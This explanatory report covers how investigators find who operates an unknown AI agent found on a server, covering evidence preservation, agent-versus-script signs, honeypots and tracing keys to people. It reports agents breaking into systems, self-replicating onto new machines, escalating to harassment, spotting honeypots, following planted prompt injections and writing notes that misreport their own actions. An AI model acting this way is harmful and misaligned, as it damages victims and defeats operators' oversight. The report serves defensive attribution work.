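# Finding out who operates an autonomous AI agent discovered on a computer system

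## What has to be found out about a discovered agent

An AI agent is an AI model that acts on computers by using software tools in a loop. It runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it, pays for it or sets its task. The operator is often not the developer, the organisation that trained the model. When an agent turns up on a computer and nobody there knows whose it is, finding its operator is a case of what security investigators call attribution, a reasoned judgement about who is behind an activity, given with a stated level of confidence.

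Suppose the administrator of a regional library network notices a server under heavy load at three in the morning. A process that no colleague recognises is running commands on it, and its log mixes those commands with remarks in plain English about what to try next. The administrator can't tell from the log whether a colleague started the process as an experiment and told nobody, an intruder put it there, or a contractor who left in the spring forgot to switch it off.

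Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people. They act through the same accounts, networks and services and leave much the same records, but different parties hold those records. The library sees commands and network addresses. If the agent sends its requests to a model hosted by a company, that company sees the requests and the account behind them, but not the library's server. Neither can link the agent to the account on its own. Even a technically strong victim may be unable to identify the operator. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous agent in July 2026 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its own models had done it. Chocron and colleagues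 think existing investigative methods are good enough for a single incident, but they worry about volume, since each case needs its own slow inquiry across several organisations.

### The parts of an agent

"Whose agent is this?" rarely has one answer, because an agent comes in parts and each part can belong to someone different.

The model is the trained system that produces the agent's text, including its commands. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access over the network, which leaves an account and usually a log. Others publish the weights and so have no customer list to check. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. If an administrator finds any part of the agent, it will probably be the harness, but its author may be someone unconnected to the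 operator who put it online for free.

An agent's instructions come from several sources. The harness's author writes some, the operator adds the task, and the agent reads more text as it works, some of which an outsider may have planted to redirect it. The agent may use different credentials (passwords and keys) for different purposes, such as one key to pay for the model and another to access the server. Its computing power may come from more than one machine, because the harness and the model can run separately, even on different continents. The control channel carries instructions to the agent and results back.

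These splits happen in practice. In June 2026 the security firm Sysdig watched an unknown user run a harness for automated break-ins through somebody else's model server, which accepted requests from anyone. Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, reports that the connections came from home internet lines in India and that the harness requested at least seven models by name. Three were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which that kind of server does not supply. The user had apparently pointed a harness made for paid services at a free one. Anyone who relied on those model names would have contacted the wrong companies. Sysdig could read the harness's instructions because they arrived at the server with every request. A month earlier it had followed a different agent whose model ran elsewhere, and it saw only that agent's actions, not the model.

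A program found on a machine may not be a full agent. Rogue Authority's *Built for an AI at the controls* (2026), an analysis written by the model Claude Opus 5.5, describes a Windows program labelled "Remote AI Agent". No model on the PC decides what the program does. It gets each instruction from a relay server, then takes a screenshot, clicks or runs a command. The analysis infers from the program's name and its step-by-step controls that the maker built it for an AI to operate. That inference is reasonable, but nobody has observed an AI operating the program. In the test, the relay server refused to register it, so no commands arrived.

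The model on a machine may also differ from the model that put it there. Palisade Research had agents break into test machines and install a working copy: weights, harness and prompt, along with a server to run them. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%, and both installed the weights of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. An investigator who identified Qwen on such a machine would still not know which model broke in.

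### Which machine, which account, which model, which person, which organisation

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, Lin separates three answers to the question of who is responsible for an intrusion: a machine, the person who pressed the keys or otherwise started it, and the party ultimately responsible. In his hypothetical case, an attack on a Defense Department computer in San Francisco comes from the home computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas, which George has taken over from Greece. George is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, and the head of the group recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service who complained about the facility that was attacked. Forensics may trace the attack from Arkansas to Greece, but it cannot show that George was at the keyboard, since someone may have stolen his login.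 It also cannot determine whether George, his gang or one of three governments is ultimately responsible. Lin holds that, without an agreed convention, that decision rests on policy and political judgement as well as fact.

Even attribution to a "machine" can mean several things. An essay by Clark and Landau, on which Lin builds, notes that people who ask for attribution may want to know who owns the machine, where it is physically located or which individual is responsible for the actions.

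Agents add two levels in between. One is the account that pays for or authorises the model's work. Chocron and colleagues define agent attribution as finding the operator, but their method identifies this account, held with the company hosting the model. The other level is the model itself, which points to a developer and, much less often, to an operator. The human level also changes. Nobody presses the keys for each step, so the person to look for is whoever launched the agent or gave it its task.

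In the library example, the machine is the library's own server and, one step back, the rented machine abroad that the logins came from. The process on the server is a harness that anyone can download. It sends requests to a model that firm A trained and firm B hosts in its cloud. The account that pays for those requests belongs to a small design studio, which left its key in published code, where someone found it. The person is unknown, and so is the responsible organisation, if there is one. These answers are all correct, but a complaint based on the account alone would go to the studio, which is a second victim. The studio may also face a large bill. Sysdig estimated in 2024 that thieves using stolen cloud credentials could run up as much as $46,000 a day in model charges.

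Identifying one level does not identify the next, though it often supplies clues, and investigators sometimes skip a level. Lin gives the example of the security firm Mandiant, which in 2013 tied a long espionage campaign to a particular unit of the Chinese army. Mandiant was highly confident about the unit but far less sure of the operators' real names.

### Is anyone in control, and is the agent copying itself?

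The administrator needs to know whose agent it is and what state it is in. A directed agent has someone who is currently giving it tasks or supervising it. An abandoned agent still runs, but nobody controls it any more. A self-propagating agent starts more copies of itself on machines it obtains, and it can be either directed or abandoned. It is therefore easier to ask separately whether anyone controls the agent and whether it is copying itself.

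| | The agent is not copying itself | The agent is copying itself |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is in control now | A thief runs an agent on a hijacked server and gives it a new task each morning | An intruder's agent installs itself on every machine it breaks into, and all the copies take orders from the intruder |
| Nobody is in control now | A contractor's price-checking agent keeps running on a prepaid account after the contractor has gone | The author of a spreading agent loses the server that steered it, and the copies spread on |

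The leftover price-checker is the most ordinary of these. Security teams can use a ready-made query, published under the heading *AI Agents*, to list agents whose owners have left the organisation or lost their accounts. The query helps with an organisation's own agents but will not list a stranger's leftover agent.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents that outlive their owners, calls such agents "feralized". It argues that the usual proposals for governing agents (identifiers, oversight duties, liability) all assume an owner who is still around, watches the agent and can be found. It also argues that an agent's behaviour drifts once nobody corrects it, because its memory fills up and somebody may replace the underlying model. An abandoned agent's current behaviour may therefore be poor evidence of what its operator originally wanted.

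Control is also a matter of degree. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a scale that runs from tools that only propose actions for a human to approve, through systems that hand control back when they meet something unexpected, to systems that run continuously subject only to a human override. An agent of the last kind could work for days without a message from its operator, and would look abandoned to an administrator watching the traffic.

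A program that copies itself from computer to computer without human input is a worm, and worms are much older than AI agents. They show that whoever launches a program may not control it afterwards. According to Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, the makers of NotPetya, a 2017 worm, designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine. It still did severe harm around the world, which Halstead and Righetti estimate at roughly $10 billion.

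The AI versions known from research suggest that a spreading agent's parts will also be scattered. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (June 2026) demonstrated a worm containing an AI agent. According to the team's summary at CleverHans, infected machines too weak to run the model send their questions to infected machines with the right processors, so a copy on one victim's computer may use a model running on another victim's. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) considered smaller hardware, including household devices such as TV boxes. They found that small models could do many of the individual steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them, while GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. In October 2026, they expected small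 models to catch up by the end of the year.

### When the operator did not want it

An agent can have an attentive operator and still do things that the operator would be horrified to learn of. Unintended activity is conduct that an agent's operator neither asked for nor knew of. Chocron and colleagues give the examples of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that swamps another company's service with requests, and a customer-retention agent that is told to reduce cancellations, discovers that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates to harassment.

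In their third example, which is harder to classify, a browsing agent reads an instruction that someone planted on a web page and starts sending data out. The operator did not want this, but the person who planted the instruction did. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a similar case, in which a compromised coding assistant called Cline gave its user's authority to a second agent that the user had never chosen or configured. The records would show that user's account, which would be very little help in finding out who wanted the result.

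Whether the operator intended the conduct is a separate question from the two in the grid. An agent told to keep a service running no matter what might start copies of itself on other machines. That agent would have a real operator, but one who didn't intend the copying. The victim can seldom determine intent from its logs, because a flood of requests looks the same whether or not someone meant it. The answer can also change during the investigation. An operator who receives a complaint and leaves the agent running now knows of the conduct and can hardly keep calling it unintended.

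### What depends on the answers

The most immediate use of this information is to decide whom to call. If a company hosts the model, it can warn the account holder, slow the agent down, suspend it or shut it off, and it can preserve the logs. If the operator runs the weights on its own machines, there is no such company, and Chocron and colleagues leave that case outside their method. The library would then have to contact whoever rents out the machine abroad. Whom to call also depends on the operator's intent. An operator whose agent is doing something unintended is the best person to call, because they want it stopped and probably know how. Calling a malicious operator would give them time to remove evidence, which is presumably why Chocron and colleagues have the hosting company keep each request confidential from the operator.

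How to shut the agent down depends on where it runs. Stopping the process on the library's server is enough only if the agent runs nowhere else. If the server was only carrying out commands from a model elsewhere, like the Windows program with its relay, whoever directs it still controls every other machine in the fleet. If the agent has copied itself, shutting down one computer is not enough, as researchers told Euronews in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) about Palisade's experiments, which used machines with deliberately planted flaws. A directed fleet at least has a control channel that responders can target. Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator on household devices would have no central point to shut off, although it might spread slowly, doubling over days. WannaCry, the other major worm of 2017, stopped after seven hours because its code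 happened to contain a kill switch, but responders can't count on an agent having one.

Liability is the least settled of these. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) observes that an AI agent adds a third party, the developer, to the traditional relationship between a principal and whoever acts for them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds the makers of the harness to those who might be responsible and calls the allocation of responsibility an unresolved challenge. Werner, a consultant at a security company, argues in the opinion piece *When the attacker has no human left to catch* that even if the AI acted on its own, that does not excuse the people who deployed it. That seems right for an operator who exists and can pay. It helps less in the cases raised by *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), where the owner has died while the agent keeps running or has hidden behind anonymous shell companies,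 because an investigator may correctly trace the agent to a name and still find nobody to sue.

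## Securing the evidence and confirming that an AI agent is at work

When an administrator finds a strange process on a server, asking colleagues whether it is theirs is a better first step than restarting the server. While waiting for replies, the administrator can copy whatever data will disappear soonest. A restart would stop the process, perhaps only until a scheduled job launched it again, and would wipe the server's working memory, which may hold the only copy of the agent's task and of the key it uses to reach its model.

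### What to copy, and in what order

Forensic investigators collect evidence in order of volatility, which means the shortest-lived first. For a suspected agent the order is roughly this:

1. Memory, saved to another machine. If the harness runs on the server, its memory may contain the task, recent exchanges with the model and keys in readable form.
2. Running processes and open network connections, with the account and the command that started each process.
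3. The agent's files: instructions, notes, scripts, configuration, stored keys and command history.
4. The whole disk, including the system's logs.
5. Records that other companies hold. The request for these should still go out on the first day, because answers are slow and the companies delete on a schedule.

The agent's files deserve more attention than those of ordinary malware. A model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to store the agent's instructions and progress, often as plain text. In OpenClaw, a popular free harness, the main files are called SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how operators use them to set an agent's personality and posting rules and to maintain continuity between sessions. *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack run through the coding agent Claude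 Code in which similar text files carried the state of the operation from one phase to the next. Because an agent may rewrite such files as it works, it is worth copying them twice, some minutes apart, and comparing the copies.

A harness called Hermes Agent accidentally exposed its operator's working files by starting a web server from its own home directory. According to Breached.company, researchers recovered keys, scripts, target lists, command history and the agent's logs, and found that the operator gave orders through a channel on the messaging app Telegram. Those files were on the attacker's machine. A victim will find this much only if the harness runs on the victim's own computer, and often it won't. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, worked through what Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, temporary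 computing environments whose memory is lost when they close.

The administrator should copy any keys but not use them. Logging in with a stranger's key may be a crime, and it would add the administrator's own traffic to records that someone must later interpret.

System logs and providers' records are kept for different lengths of time. The host's system logs often go back only about four weeks before the machine overwrites them. As of 2025, Amazon's cloud showed customers 90 days of changes to their accounts by default, while Google's kept records of administrators' actions for 400 days and most other logs for 30. Records of network traffic usually exist only if the customer switched them on beforehand. OpenAI's standard terms for developers let it keep requests and answers for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and some customers had arranged for it to keep none. An investigator who takes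 five weeks to work out which company hosts the model may therefore find that the company has deleted the conversation, though it still has the account record. A provider will seldom hand over a customer's data on request, but it can agree to preserve the data until the legal paperwork is ready.

An agent's own logs may be altered, so records kept by parties it could not reach are stronger evidence. An agent's notes can also be wrong even if nobody has tampered with them. In mid-2026 Sysdig analysed JADEPUFFER, a ransomware operation run by an agent that encrypted and deleted a victim's files. SC Media reports that the agent's running commentary described a backup of the files at an outside address, but Sysdig found no evidence that the files had gone there. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note matched an example address from developer documentation, so the model may have reproduced it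 from its training data, and treating it as the operator's wallet could have misled investigators.

### Cutting the agent off or watching it

The argument for cutting the agent off immediately is that agents can act very quickly. In the intrusion that Sysdig recorded in May 2026, an agent went from the first compromised program to a full copy of an internal database in less than an hour, and the final theft took under two minutes. If an administrator decides to watch until morning, the incident may be over by then. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, advises defenders to revoke credentials, end login sessions, freeze software pipelines and isolate cloud accounts at the same time. Doing all of this together matters because an agent that loses one way in can try the next within seconds.

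Watching the agent before shutting it down is useful mainly for attribution. A live agent may receive new tasks, and their source and timing are among the best clues to whether anyone is in charge. It may also contact other machines under the same control that the victim would not otherwise learn about. Shutting it down ends the chance to observe this activity and can warn an operator who still has time to delete evidence.

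An administrator can contain the agent and still preserve some evidence by pausing a virtual machine with its memory intact, or by leaving the process running and blocking its route to everything except the investigators' own equipment. In the second case, an agent whose model runs elsewhere will soon stall, but it may first try its alternatives and so reveal them. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more elaborate arrangement, in which a defending model reads a website's source code in advance and plans traps for the site. Once the system confirms that a visitor is an attacker, it sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the site, so that even a successful break-in doesn't affect the real one. Decoys can also waste an agent's time. Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports tests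 in which deceptive text reduced successful attacks by up to 91% and made a success 23 times as expensive.

All this takes preparation that a regional library will not have done. For most victims, it is sensible to copy the machine's memory and record its network connections, which takes minutes, and then cut off all access at once. Leaving the agent running to watch it is defensible if it is already confined and someone competent is awake to supervise it, but hard to justify while it is attacking other people's machines.

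### Telling an agent from a script or a person

A process that runs commands could be controlled by an agent, a script with fixed steps, or a person typing through a remote connection. Most signs of an agent rule out either the script or the person, but not both.

| Sign | Could a script produce it? | Could a person produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Commands a second or two apart for long stretches | Yes, easily | Hardly |
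| A fitting repair after an unexpected error | Only if its author foresaw the error | Yes, but seldom within seconds |
| Chatty comments and reasoning in the code | Yes, if a model wrote the script earlier | Yes, by pasting code from a chatbot |
| Requests to a model service that alternate with commands | Yes, if it uses a model for one step | Yes, with an assistant open alongside |
| A sensible answer to planted text | Hardly | Yes, usually more slowly |

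The best recent figures on pace come from Unit 42. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which attackers handed break-ins to AI agents that used standard tools but left distinct traces. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026, with a median gap between commands of 23.9 seconds under human control and 1.4 seconds once the agent took over. One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity. Since a person set the goal and provided the first access in these campaigns, a single log can contain both human and agent activity, and it is useful to mark where the pace changes.

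An agent's pace is also uneven, because the model needs time to produce each decision. daily.dev summarises an experiment in which a decoy website received 58 requests in 19 minutes from one exit node of the anonymity network Tor. The requests came in bursts separated by pauses, and the visitor changed tools and strategy partway through. Scripts can also pause, and some harnesses send several commands at once, so pauses are weak evidence of an agent unless the next command depends on the previous response.

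A better test is whether each command depends on the output of the one before. ZeroHunt, a security vendor commenting on Sysdig's May case, points out that each command used a value from the previous command's output, which a fixed list of steps would not supply. This dependence is easier to see when something goes wrong. Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER* describes how that agent created an account whose login then failed. Thirty-one seconds later it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the account, fixed the cause of the fault and created the account again, and the login worked. A good engineer could have written the repair, but probably not that quickly, and a script could have done so only if someone had expected that particular fault. A script that retries a step also sends the same text again, whereas an agent tends to phrase the command differently or try another method. One of Unit 42's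 agents tried five ways in a row to gain higher privileges.

Comments in scripts can also point to an agent. Trent (2026) observes in *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts* that people who write malicious scripts rarely document their intentions in them, while agents do so by default. In every campaign in Unit 42's report, the agents organised their commands under section headers and wrote overly descriptive comments, and in more than half they left step-by-step reasoning in their scripts. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because campaigns without such traces would have been harder to recognise as the work of agents. Comments show only that a model wrote the code, so a person may have got the script from a chatbot earlier and be running it by hand.

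Calls to a model service are nearly conclusive evidence of an AI agent when the suspicious process itself makes them and commands follow each answer. They are weaker evidence when seen only as network traffic, because many offices use such services all day, and Unit 42 warns that intruders can hijack an organisation's own AI tools so that the intruders' traffic blends in with expected traffic. The absence of such calls does not rule out an agent, since the model may be running on the machine itself, or the harness may be running elsewhere and sending only finished commands.

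The library's log mixes commands with remarks about what to try next, which suggests an AI agent. The evidence would be much stronger if the administrator found a single stretch in which the commands both came too fast for a person and were adapted to something no script's author could have anticipated.

### Planted text and honeypots

Investigators can also try to prompt an AI agent to reveal itself. A honeypot is a decoy computer that attracts intruders and records what they do. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, built one at Palisade Research to find out how often AI agents were already attacking machines on the open internet. They modified a standard decoy for remote logins, placed it at ten network addresses in various countries, and attracted attackers with domain names that suggested government and defence systems. They planted messages for a language model in the login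 banner, the output of common commands and some files. One message mentioned a secret command that needed the name of the first US president. An ordinary attack program would ignore this, but an agent might comply. If it did, a second message asked about its original instructions.

A curious human could comply too, so the team also measured response times. Its own test agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Speed alone could not separate agents from ordinary attack programs, most of which were just as fast, so the honeypot required an answer that was both sensible and quick.

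In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight possible agents, roughly one per million interactions. One of them had a median response time of 1.7 seconds and passed both tests. Another answered the planted text but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person playing along. By December 2025, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* page showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 possible agents and three confirmed ones. These counts are now out of date, and they were minimums even then, because an agent that read the planted text and ignored it was recorded as an ordinary program.

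Agents now ignore planted instructions more often. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) note in *Say Shibboleth* that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist them. Attackers' agents can also be told how to spot decoys. The paper cites an agent that correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed what to look for, and in 19% without that list. Instead of hiding an order in their own decoy, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues have it offer something an intruder wants, such as a set of passwords, and require a written change record before releasing it. The agent writes the record to complete its own task, which gives investigators a sample of its prose. They use this sample mainly to identify the model. Spotting a trap may not help an agent much. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* cites work by Prinos and colleagues in which agents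 kept acting on traps they had said they recognised.

Planted text still works well on agents that have a reason to follow it. *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) describes an example from NetworkManager, a Linux project. The project added a line to the file that coding agents read for guidance, telling them to include the word "biblioklept" (a book thief) in anything they write to the maintainers. The maintainers can then search for the word to find contributions written by agents.

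An administrator could leave a similar harmless request where the unknown process will read it. A quick, relevant reply would be good evidence of a language model, but silence would be very weak evidence either way. Because the request also changes the behaviour under investigation, the administrator should leave it only after copying the evidence, and should record its exact text and time. The request should ask only for a text reply. Some decoys go further and try to run code on the attacker's machine. Pasquini and colleagues regard this as a form of hacking back, and the machine may belong to another victim.

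### How the signs mislead

Moltbook, a discussion site meant only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and became famous within days for posts in which agents appeared to found a religion and declare hostility to humanity. People were behind many of these posts. The site had left its credentials unsecured, and security researcher Ian Ahl told TechCrunch, according to iAfrica, that for a time anyone could take an agent's token and pose as that agent.

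In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to try to separate those that agents made on their own from those that people prompted. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals. A person who tells it to post immediately breaks the pattern. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. An account that posts every four hours, give or take a few minutes, scores close to zero. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1.0 as human-influenced. Li also traced six viral phenomena and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

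The low scores are more convincing than the high ones. *Autoreflection* (2026) argues that an agent can post off schedule because another account mentioned it, because the site made it wait and retry, or because someone closed the laptop it ran on. *Form Without Function* (2026) looked at posts and comments together for 100 of the most active agents and found 99 of them irregular, yet the busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person. Li's own check is also less reassuring than he suggests. Promotional language and other signs of human prompting in the posts were not significantly associated with irregular timing. Li concludes that wording and rhythm capture different kinds of human involvement, but the same result would appear if irregular timing were a poor measure of human involvement. For an unknown process on a server, a steady rhythm is therefore good evidence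 of automation, but an unsteady one doesn't show that a person is running it by hand.

The Windows program labelled "Remote AI Agent" misleads in the other direction, because its name and design suggest an AI. The label also appears in its internal build name and startup entry. The program offers still screenshots instead of a live view of the screen, and it lacks the file browser and keystroke recorder that human intruders usually want. A person would find it very slow to use. But Rogue Authority acknowledges that a fixed script could send the same instructions, and nothing in the program refers to a particular model or AI service. Since nobody saw its controller, an incident report that said "AI agent found" would go beyond the evidence. To confirm an agent, someone has to observe the loop, in which a result goes out and a new command that depends on it comes back.

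### Reading thousands of log entries with a model

A person can check a few dozen commands for these signs, but agents produce far more. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events during a July intrusion into its systems, which it later learned was carried out by OpenAI's models. It used its own AI agents to read these events, reconstruct the timeline, extract indicators such as addresses and file names, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

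Hugging Face's team first sent the logs to leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because logs full of real attack commands look much like a request for help with an attack. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with open weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. This is easier for a company with its own processors. A library would more likely have to ask an outside response firm whether it has a model ready.

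Hugging Face did not publish an error rate for the analysis, and a model's misreading of a log can sound as confident as a correct reading. Each claim in a machine-written timeline should therefore cite the original log entries, so that a person can check at least the claims on which the attribution will rest. The logs also contain text that the intruding agent wrote or passed along, some of which may be phrased as instructions. The model reading the logs should therefore have no tools that could carry them out.

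## Tracing machines, accounts and keys to a person or organisation

After copying the evidence, the library's administrator mostly has indicators, which are traces that investigators can match against other cases. These are a network address, a login, a key for a model service and some file names. To identify an operator, someone has to find the record linked to each indicator and then the person linked to that record. Investigators have done this with human intruders for decades, and much of their practice works for agents too. It works worst where it depends on a person having chosen the tools, written the code or kept office hours.

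### The Diamond Model and the Q Model

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) breaks an intrusion into single events. In each event, an adversary uses a capability (a tool or technique) over infrastructure against a victim. These four features are the corners of a diamond, and each has its own confidence value. Lines join the corners that can reveal something about each other. The basic diamond has no line between victim and adversary, so an investigator who starts from the victim has to go through the capability or the infrastructure to reach the adversary.

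Moving along these lines is called pivoting. In Caltagirone and colleagues' example, a victim finds a malicious program that contains the domain name of the server controlling it. The domain leads to a network address. The victim's firewall logs show which other machines have contacted that address, and the address's registration details may point to the adversary. Each step depends on someone having kept the right record, and the last step, from registration details to the adversary, fails most often.

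An agent fits this scheme with some adjustment. A hosted model belongs in both the capability corner, because it produces the commands, and the infrastructure corner, because a company supplies it and keeps an account record. The agent should stay out of the adversary corner, however independently it acts, because putting it there would leave no person or organisation to look for. Caltagirone and colleagues allow for two parties in that corner, the person who carries out the intrusion and the "customer" who benefits from it. With an agent, the person who carries out the intrusion may be whoever launched it, and the customer may be whoever wanted the result.

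They also distinguish infrastructure the adversary owns from infrastructure an intermediary controls, whether or not the intermediary knows the adversary is using it. Victims usually see only the intermediary and mistake it for the adversary. In the library's case, the design studio is such an intermediary, because the model is billed to its leaked key.

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, think the Diamond Model's mathematical notation may suggest more precision than investigators have. Their own Q Model has three layers. At the technical layer, investigators ask how the intrusion worked. At the operational layer, they add non-technical information and ask what sort of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have mounted it. At the strategic layer, they ask who is responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the technical layer to the strategic one, because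 a log can show which command ran but seldom why anyone wanted it to run.

Drawing on more kinds of source helps most at the upper layers of attribution. In the late 1990s, the Moonlight Maze investigation looked into the theft of data from US government networks. Investigators used intercepted communications, human informants and overhead images of suspected buildings as well as computer forensics. Rid and Buchanan say this allowed the investigators to attribute the theft to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. A library doesn't have intelligence sources like these, so it would be unwise for it to give a strategic answer from its own logs alone.

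Agents weaken one of the usual clues to who is behind an attack, the choice of target. Rid and Buchanan use this clue when they reason that stolen card numbers suggest criminals and stolen military plans suggest an intelligence agency. The inference works if a person chose the target. An agent told to find something vulnerable may choose whatever is widely installed or looks easy to attack, and its list of victims is then weak evidence of its operator's interests.

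### Weighing competing hypotheses

Under both models, the analyst should keep several explanations open at once. The best-known method for this is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed and which Caltagirone and colleagues recommend. The analyst writes down every plausible explanation, compares each piece of evidence with all of them, and looks hardest for evidence that contradicts an explanation. The analyst then keeps the explanation with the least evidence against it. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between them, even if it is dramatic.

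Suppose the library has three explanations: the contractor forgot to switch the agent off, an intruder found the studio's leaked key, or the studio runs the agent itself. The key belongs to the studio, but all three explanations predict that, because the contractor used to work there too. The process runs under the contractor's old login, which fits the contractor but also fits an intruder who bought the password. The login first connected from the rented machine abroad two months after the contractor left, which makes the contractor a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. If the company hosting the model then reports that dozens of unrelated machines used the same key that week, the intruder becomes the best explanation, because leaked keys get passed around. The administrator should then ask what evidence would rule out an intruder. A payment for the rented machine from the contractor's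 bank card would almost do so.

Caltagirone and colleagues also ask analysts to draw supposed events differently from observed ones. They consider confusing the two a common and dangerous mistake. An agent makes this mistake easier, because its notes describe intentions, guesses and completed actions in the same confident tone.

### The records and who holds them

Most of the useful records belong to companies that will not release them to a stranger. In the United States, a subpoena can obtain an account holder's name, address, connection times and means of payment. Further records may require a court order, and the contents of messages normally require a warrant. These rules were written with telephones and email in mind, and it is less settled how they apply to conversations with a model. A victim without police help can sue an unknown defendant and ask the court for a subpoena, which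 may produce a name but not private messages. English courts can order a company that has become involved in someone else's wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer. Requests between governments often take months, but since August 2026, authorities in most EU countries have been able to order a provider in another member state to produce data within ten days.

| Trail | Who holds the record | What usually obtains it |
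|---|---|---|
| Rented server | The hosting company, or a reseller | Subpoena for the account, warrant for the disk |
| Payment | A bank, card company or cryptocurrency exchange | Subpoena or court order |
| Domain name | The registrar, or a privacy service in front of it | A disclosure request, then a subpoena |
| Model-service key | The company hosting the model, or a reseller | Subpoena for the account, usually a warrant for the conversations |
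| Messaging account | The messaging company | A court order, often through another country |
| Reused handle | Code sites, forums and archived web pages | Usually a public search |
| Language and working hours | The investigators' own logs and recovered files | Nothing further |

How much a server can reveal depends on how the adversary got it. Rid and Buchanan distinguish hijacked, rented and owned machines. A hijacked machine leads to another victim, a rented one to registration details and logs, and an owned one perhaps to a physical place. Hosting companies reassign addresses, so a request for customer records needs the exact time and time zone, or it may produce the next customer's name. Operators can also use software to rent machines. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a group that used AI to automate much of its work, including acquiring infrastructure.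 If an agent fills in the sign-up form, it may make up the name.

Someone usually has to pay for the machines and accounts an agent uses, and a card payment is often the quickest way to find the payer's legal name. Stolen and prepaid cards don't identify the payer. Cryptocurrency transfers are recorded publicly but without names. If anyone has the name, it is usually the exchange that converted the coins into ordinary money. The agent's autonomy makes little difference to tracing payments unless the operator pays for nothing, as when the agent uses a stolen key on a hijacked machine.

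Domain records used to be the easiest way to trace an operator. Since 2018, largely because of EU privacy law, registrars have hidden most owners' details from public view, and many of those details were false anyway. Caltagirone and colleagues point out that even a false name can be useful, because someone who gives the same one every time creates a persona that investigators can follow. They cite an investigation that went from the domains in one malicious program to their registrant, and from there to other domains that the same adversary probably controlled but had not yet used. An agent can easily invent a new registrant for every domain, and investigators could then no longer link its domains this way.

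Model-service keys are the only new trail on the list. The company hosting the model can use a key found in memory or in a settings file to identify the account, its sign-up details and payments, and the IP addresses that other requests came from. The account may belong to a victim, such as the studio, or to a reseller with thousands of customers.

Messaging accounts are more useful for tracing who operates an agent than they were for tracing human intruders. An agent that works unattended for days still needs some way to take orders and report back, and a messaging app is convenient. The account at the other end belongs to whoever gives the orders, unless it has been hijacked, so this evidence doesn't depend on choices the agent made itself. Telegram ties accounts to phone numbers, although these can be borrowed or bought. Since September 2024 it has said it will give authorities a suspect's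 phone number and IP address in response to a valid legal request.

Investigators have identified people through handles they reused. Rid and Buchanan describe how Nathaniel Hartley of the security firm CrowdStrike started from the handle "cpyy", which appeared in a series of intrusions. Registration data connected it to a man called Chen Ping, whose online photo album had a folder named "office". Details in the pictures led Hartley to a building in Shanghai, the headquarters of a unit of the Chinese army. The operator of the drug market Silk Road used the same username to advertise the site and in a post that led to an email address with his real name. Rid and Buchanan found FireEye and Kaspersky more sceptical of this kind of research. Anyone can adopt somebody else's handle. If an agent chose its own account names, they won't lead to the operator's old forum posts, so the handles worth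 searching for are those in files the operator wrote.

### What weakens when an agent does the work

Language is a weak clue to who operates an agent. Rid and Buchanan discuss the Careto spying program, in which investigators found Spanish slang that they doubted a non-native speaker would use, but add that language clues are fairly easy to fake. A model writes fluent comments in whichever language its prompt and training favour, so the English remarks in the library's log don't show where the operator grew up. The operator's own messages are better evidence, although a model can translate those too.

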